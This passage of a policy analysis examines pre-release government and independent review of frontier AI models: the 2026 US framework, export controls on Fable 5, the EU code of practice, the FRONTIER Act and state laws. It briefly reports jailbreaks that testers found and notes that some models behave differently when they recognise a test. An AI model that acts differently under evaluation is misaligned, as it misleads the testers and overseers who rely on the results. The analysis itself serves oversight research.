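The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and met with companies about it on August 4. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, although the order had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". However, Anthropic says it spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

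The White House decided not to publish the framework, so most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights developers do not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would store a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

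Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes it more likely that the government tests the product customers will get. Energy Star had trouble ensuring this until certifiers began taking samples from shops. But the later a review starts, the more expensive it is for a developer to fix a serious fault.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A voluntary American review would probably not have attracted the leading Chinese developers of these models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the review relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". But the exclusion also covers American open models. Review before release would be especially useful for these because a developer can't recall downloaded weights,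 whereas it can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks, as the order does. Developers who knew the exact test questions could prepare for those alone, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. A detailed test of hacking ability might also help hackers. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the order does not require those to be secret.

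Secrecy also affects who takes part, because a company that wasn't invited to the briefing has to decide whether to join the program without knowing its terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the government is quietly giving invited companies a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasons behind any result. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

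By then the president had added another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it and said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

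The task force had adopted its charter by October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120-day clock started when the task force adopted its charter, it will end in mid-February 2027.

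### A voluntary program or a licensing system?

Some observers think the government created a licensing system in June 2026 without admitting it. Others think the program is voluntary and the emergency measure was separate from it.

The order and the timing support the view that the restrictions and the framework were separate. The government restricted Fable 5 about seven weeks before the framework was finished, under export control powers that do not depend on the order. It acted on a specific report and lifted the restrictions after 18 days. A legal commentator argued in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless a new or existing law allowed it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

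Critics who look at what companies had to do say that review is mandatory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that an order presented as voluntary had established mandatory approval. From the political left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It also argues that the administration's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer.

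The Center for American Progress accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to a president having this power without public rules or court review. It says officials could, for example, secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, but it does not claim this has happened.

The two episodes differ legally. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license, but only to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ending the restrictions said a license was "no longer required" to export either model. OpenAI received a request, and no law prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

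In practice the difference was probably small. The export controls on Anthropic had taken effect immediately, so OpenAI had reason to fear an equally sudden order if it refused. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a threat like this leads a firm to accept a costlier voluntary agreement.

In the summer of 2026, the review therefore worked much like licensing for a leading American developer with a model that was good at hacking. It is less clear that it still does, because officials improvised both decisions before they had a settled process. Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable 5 restrictions chaotic and said they "may have provided a preview" of how the administration will regulate AI. The best test would be for a leading developer to refuse a review and release its model anyway, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried in June.

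### The British institute's access

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. That month, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access. Developers later cooperated more, and the institute helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's safeguards. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

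In 2026, Britain's access to new models also came to depend on the US government. City AM, a London newspaper, reported in September that the US government had asked to test new models first. Another newspaper described a stricter request, that models not be shared with Britain at all before release. Even the milder request would leave Britain no time to test a model before release if the American review took 30 days and the developer released the model as soon as the review ended.

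Losing the British institute would weaken the whole review. When two governments test the same model, each can catch problems the other missed, and a developer that satisfies one still has to satisfy the other. The administration dropped its request in October. But the framework could still exclude foreign governments from its trusted partners. Whether it would was unclear in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

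### The European code of practice

The European Union uses a voluntary code to help companies comply with a binding law. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties.

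A company may refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Refusing gave Meta some flexibility but did not exempt it from the law, whereas a company that stays out of CAISI's program has no equivalent legal duty to test its models.

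Companies that sign the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each new high-risk model around the time they release it. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. These powers give companies a strong reason to take the code seriously but do less to make outside evaluators strict, because developers can generally choose their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform.

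### Did any review change or delay a release?

The published evidence comes down to a few cases:

| Product | What testers found | Change to the product | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Known jailbreaks usually worked | None reported | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Fixed within one business day | None; it was already on sale |
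| Fable 5, 2026 | A jailbreak, found by Amazon | New classifier | Offline for 19 days after its launch |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Not disclosed | "Many changes", not described | General release 13 days after the limited preview |

Outside testing has led to changes in AI products, but the best-documented changes came after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its testers found two flaws in the version already on sale. Another company's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it does not say whether CAISI tested Fable 5's original safeguards before the launch or only afterward.

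The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence that a government review can delay a general release. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The release is weaker evidence that the review was rigorous, because neither OpenAI nor the government has identified a dangerous fault that the extra tests found. The delay may have made the model safer, or it may only have given officials time to decide what to do.

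Reviews may also achieve more than the public record shows, because developers may fix problems when they know a test is coming. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The prospect of government testing may have encouraged this, but so may the company's own worries about releasing such a capable model. In CAISI's other evaluations, the testers' findings could have led developers to repair or postpone several models, or none.

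## What would keep AI model review well attended and rigorous?

AI models differ from lamps, drugs and crops in several ways, so some lessons from the older review programs matter more for AI and others need changing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Very few companies build frontier models. The size thresholds in a safety framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. INPO is the closest precedent for a review that needs nearly every firm to join, but its members rarely competed with one another in 1979. AI developers compete fiercely and have more to lose by sharing what they know.

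A small market also makes a reviewer more dependent on each client. If five developers pay it equally, losing one costs it a fifth of its income. UL has so many clients that losing one lamp maker would barely affect its income.

A developer can change a model after it passes review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behavior can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. Energy Star's practice of testing what customers actually get is therefore even more useful for AI, and an approval that lasts five years, as under the SAFETY Act, would soon be out of date.

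Boiler inspectors had years of experience with earlier rules before most states adopted a common code, but AI testers have no settled science to rely on, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former AI officials from the NSA and NIST. Models outgrow the tests, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. The Orange Book and Pre-Cert are better guides than the boiler code. Both suffered from vague criteria, which is a reason to try out AI tests before using them to decide whether a company may sell a model.

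Much of the expertise is inside the companies, as it was in nuclear power. INPO borrows inspectors from other utilities, but an OpenAI engineer who examined an unreleased Google model would learn a direct rival's secrets, so AI reviewers will probably have to hire their own experts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. Government testers also need enough staff. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staffing changes have affected CAISI, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

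For a leading developer, delay is likely to cost more than fees. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $300 million a month. A 30-day wait would cost up to $300 million, far more than a $5 million testing fee. Small manufacturers in Energy Star worried most about the expense of tests, but a large AI developer will care more about how long a review takes and whether it can predict the end date.

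Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test. As with Volkswagen's cars, the remedy is to test the models in realistic conditions and keep monitoring them after release.

Finally, a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it, whereas a faulty heater in a warehouse endangers few people. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its products. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

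### Current proposals and laws

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that leading developers voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The White House was considering a similar regulator that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but it was unclear who would fund it or which tests it would use.

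The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations, including UL Solutions, that could benefit from demand for such audits.

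The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Verifiers would report at least every six months on whether a developer's safety plan and practices are adequate. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January.

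According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also require outside evaluations but would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected after the draft leaked in October, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

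Three states already have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the same requirements for safety plans and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only Illinois, under SB 315, will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act is meant to override all three laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Illinois audits might therefore never begin, but the bill would require a similar annual audit nationwide.

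In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Proposal or law | Who takes part | Who picks and pays the reviewer | Left undecided |
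|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Volunteers at first; later, all frontier models on the US market | The body runs the tests, mostly with industry money | How to protect the body from its funders |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse assigns auditors; an industry fee pays for them | How to pay for audits if large developers stay out |
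| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Developers, with encouragement from insurers and government buyers | Private auditors; payment method open | How to pay auditors without making them dependent |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers | The developer hires a licensed verifier | Conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | The developer may pay a self-certified evaluator | Standards for evaluators and for a safe model |
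| Paris Call | Companies that signed | Not specified | When outside testing is "appropriate" |
| California and New York laws | Large developers publish plans; no required audit | No required reviewer | How outsiders can verify the plans |
| Illinois law | Large developers, from 2028 | The developer hires an auditor | Which auditing standards apply |

### Who pays and assigns the reviewer

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audits. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still knows that the developer can hire someone else next year. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest under a reform that included assigning them at random and paying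 them centrally.

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their evaluator. An evaluator may see trade secrets and unfixed security weaknesses, so a careless one could do great damage. Competition among evaluators might also reward skill. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would build track records and could lose their licenses for biased or shoddy work. But it also expects developers to avoid verifiers known for being slow, and a thorough verifier may well be slow. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license at all. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", Hashim reports.

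The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against lenient verifiers. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of losing a license matters a great deal because the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The Commerce Department could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. These assessments would work as back-checks if the department ordered them regularly and used a different verifier.

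The Federation of American Scientists prefers a network of private auditors, partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Its plan is closer to the Gujarat reform because developers would not choose their auditors. But the plan's industry fee is opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor might stop paying. A clearinghouse could instead let developers reject an assigned auditor over a conflict of interest or security concern, but not pick the replacement.

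A FINRA-style body would prevent developers from shopping among reviewers, but it would depend on developers for money. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. A compulsory charge would be safer than donations, which a developer could withdraw after a bad result. New York charges large developers a share of the cost of its oversight office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

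The White House plan would let Wall Street firms help set the standards along with AI companies, according to Claims Journal. This could make review stricter, because banks have much to lose from AI-enabled cyberattacks and would benefit from a careful reviewer, as fire insurers did from UL.

### Antitrust risk

An industry-run reviewer would bring competitors together to discuss when their products are safe to sell, and a court might treat some of those discussions as collusion. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

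The suit concerns statements about slowing development rather than shared safety tests, and the allegations may fail. But Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers "if deemed necessary", which is close to what the subscribers object to. The Supreme Court's 1982 decision against ASME also shows that a respected standards organization can be liable if a company uses it against a competitor.

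Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could lower their antitrust risk by giving technical advice and letting a government agency or independent board decide what a model must pass and when its developer may release it.

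### What to publish and what to hide

The Cato Institute argues that the government should hide only details that could help attackers. If it also hides the criteria and results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political connections. Test questions should stay secret, and Hassabis wants the standards body to eventually write its own.

The case for keeping reviewers' findings secret is stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that some findings will be sensitive for national security, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Developers may also speak more openly if they know their answers will stay private, as INPO's defenders say of nuclear plant staff.

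The FRONTIER Act is meant to balance these concerns. A developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days and explain the redactions. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction they considered too broad. In Illinois, developers will have to publish a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

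A review program could, at little risk, publish which version the reviewer tested, how much time and access the reviewer had, and whether the developer fixed any serious faults. It could also list the developers that declined, so that customers notice a missing review.

Readers also need to know how much a reviewer accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the next level up for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

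A published standard also has to be demanding. The Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with the law's requirements for safety plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers write those plans themselves, so, as with ISO 14001, a company might pass by following a weak one.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the precautions are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the bill does not specify how to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly pandemic. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model, much as companies and the NSA's evaluators disagreed about the Orange Book.

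### How long a review may take

A fixed time limit on review lets developers plan a launch and prevents officials from delaying a model indefinitely. Competition makes developers more impatient. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly over government approval of models, according to Claims Journal.

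But 30 days may be too short to understand a new and dangerous ability, and a deadline gives developers a reason to hand over documents late. The 30 days could start only when the reviewer has everything it needs, and be extended only if it identifies a specific serious problem.

What happens when a review runs out of time also matters. An understaffed reviewer will let dangerous models through if developers may then release them, and will delay safe ones if developers have to wait. Hassabis's proposal does not specify which rule would apply once review became mandatory.

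The FRONTIER Act avoids this choice because it does not require a verifier to finish reviewing a model before release. A developer could launch a model with its own transparency report, and the verifier's next regular report might come up to six months later. This would spare developers a routine delay but give the first users less protection.

### Testing again after a change

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as company governance in depth, while software would monitor the model continuously. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to report that a favorable finding no longer held.

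Developers should be able to release urgent safety fixes immediately and have the reviewer check them afterward. Requiring a full review for every update would be a mistake because it could delay repairs. If OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent had needed a 30-day review before release, attackers would have had another month to exploit the flaws.

Other changes, such as giving a model control of a user's computer or publishing its weights, deserve a new review before release. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to define which changes are substantial. A developer could get advance approval for a plan of expected changes, as medical device makers can from the FDA. The Illinois law already requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but the developer writes the report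 itself.

### What refusal should cost

The best argument for starting with a voluntary program is that nobody yet knows how well the tests work. A mandatory test that misses the main dangers could delay safe models and give people false confidence in dangerous ones. A trial period could expose such weaknesses early, as the Pre-Cert pilot did.

But with only a handful of important developers, even a short voluntary period could leave a serious gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a release from the first day. Hassabis would make review mandatory later, but he sets no date and no criterion for when it has proved itself. A developer that preferred the voluntary system could therefore keep arguing that the tests were not ready. Legislators could prevent this by setting a date when review becomes mandatory unless they vote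 to postpone it.

A fine has to be large enough to deter developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing to hire a verifier could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The maximum fine would be about a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above that level, but less than 1 percent for one that earned $50 billion a year. According to Carahsoft, Illinois's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A leading developer could easily afford these. Anthropic's June framework would tie fines to worldwide revenue, so they would grow with the company.

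Rewards can also encourage participation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI. A similar purchasing rule increased the number of evaluated security products after 2002. Hassabis expects developers to value the title of "Frontier Lab", but a company would earn it for its model's capabilities rather than its safety. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would extend its liability shield to developers that sign a qualifying agreement with a federal agency, so it could reward developers more for signing an agreement than for passing a review.

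A reviewer's findings also matter more if someone can stop a dangerous release. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would allow this only for imminent risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an order that takes effect immediately. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' judgment.

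The restrictions on Fable 5 show why a developer might want a court involved. But a model could do great harm before a judge decided the case. The FRONTIER Act would protect against arbitrary orders in a different way, by barring federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have ruled out export controls if officials had justified them on those grounds.

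### Should a disclosure lead to a penalty?

A developer that expects punishment for reporting a fault has a reason to hide it, or not to look for it. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a fault the developer reports and 20 for one it hides, and outsiders have a 30 percent chance of discovering a hidden fault. The expected penalty for hiding the fault is then 6, compared with 10 for reporting it. Dropping the penalty for prompt reports would make reporting the better choice. So would raising the penalty for hiding a fault to 40, which would raise the expected penalty for hiding it to 12.

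Leniency for developers who report problems could let a reckless one release a harmful model, report the problem and escape punishment. A good rule would protect reporting without excusing earlier recklessness or reducing victims' compensation. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as it leaves no gap in liability.

A company may fear that something it tells a voluntary reviewer will become evidence against it. After the November 2026 elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that those commitments matched what they told legislators and regulators.

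Clear rules about what reviewers must report could reduce that fear. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk, and few people would want a verifier to keep such a risk secret. But verifiers could also refer any violation of the bill's verification rules to federal and state attorneys general, which might make developers guarded in ordinary conversations with verifiers.

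New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). With a shorter deadline, officials learn of incidents sooner, but the first report is more likely to be wrong. Officials could accept corrections without penalty if the developer made the first report in good faith.

### Open models and smaller developers

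The federal framework of August 2026 exempts open models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described as less capable than the best American models. The exemption also avoids burdening researchers and small companies that build on free models. But Kimi K3's release suggests that the gap in ability can be small.

Hassabis would apply the same tests to any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. This is the better approach, since openness does not make a model less dangerous. A developer planning to publish a model's weights could get one thorough review beforehand. An emergency order after publication would come too late, because under the FRONTIER Act it would bind the developer and people working with it, but not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

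Smaller developers need different treatment because a fixed cost hurts them more. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it targets only a "handful of companies" and spares startups, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The act would require a verifier only for developers that meet the revenue test and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A company that spent less but trained a dangerous model would have lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report and reporting serious incidents.

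That gap could widen as developers learn to build capable models more cheaply. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Hassabis would instead choose which models to cover based on their results on regularly updated tests. A small developer might not know whether its model would be covered, so the reviewer could offer a short, free screening test and reserve the full review for models that scored above the test's threshold.
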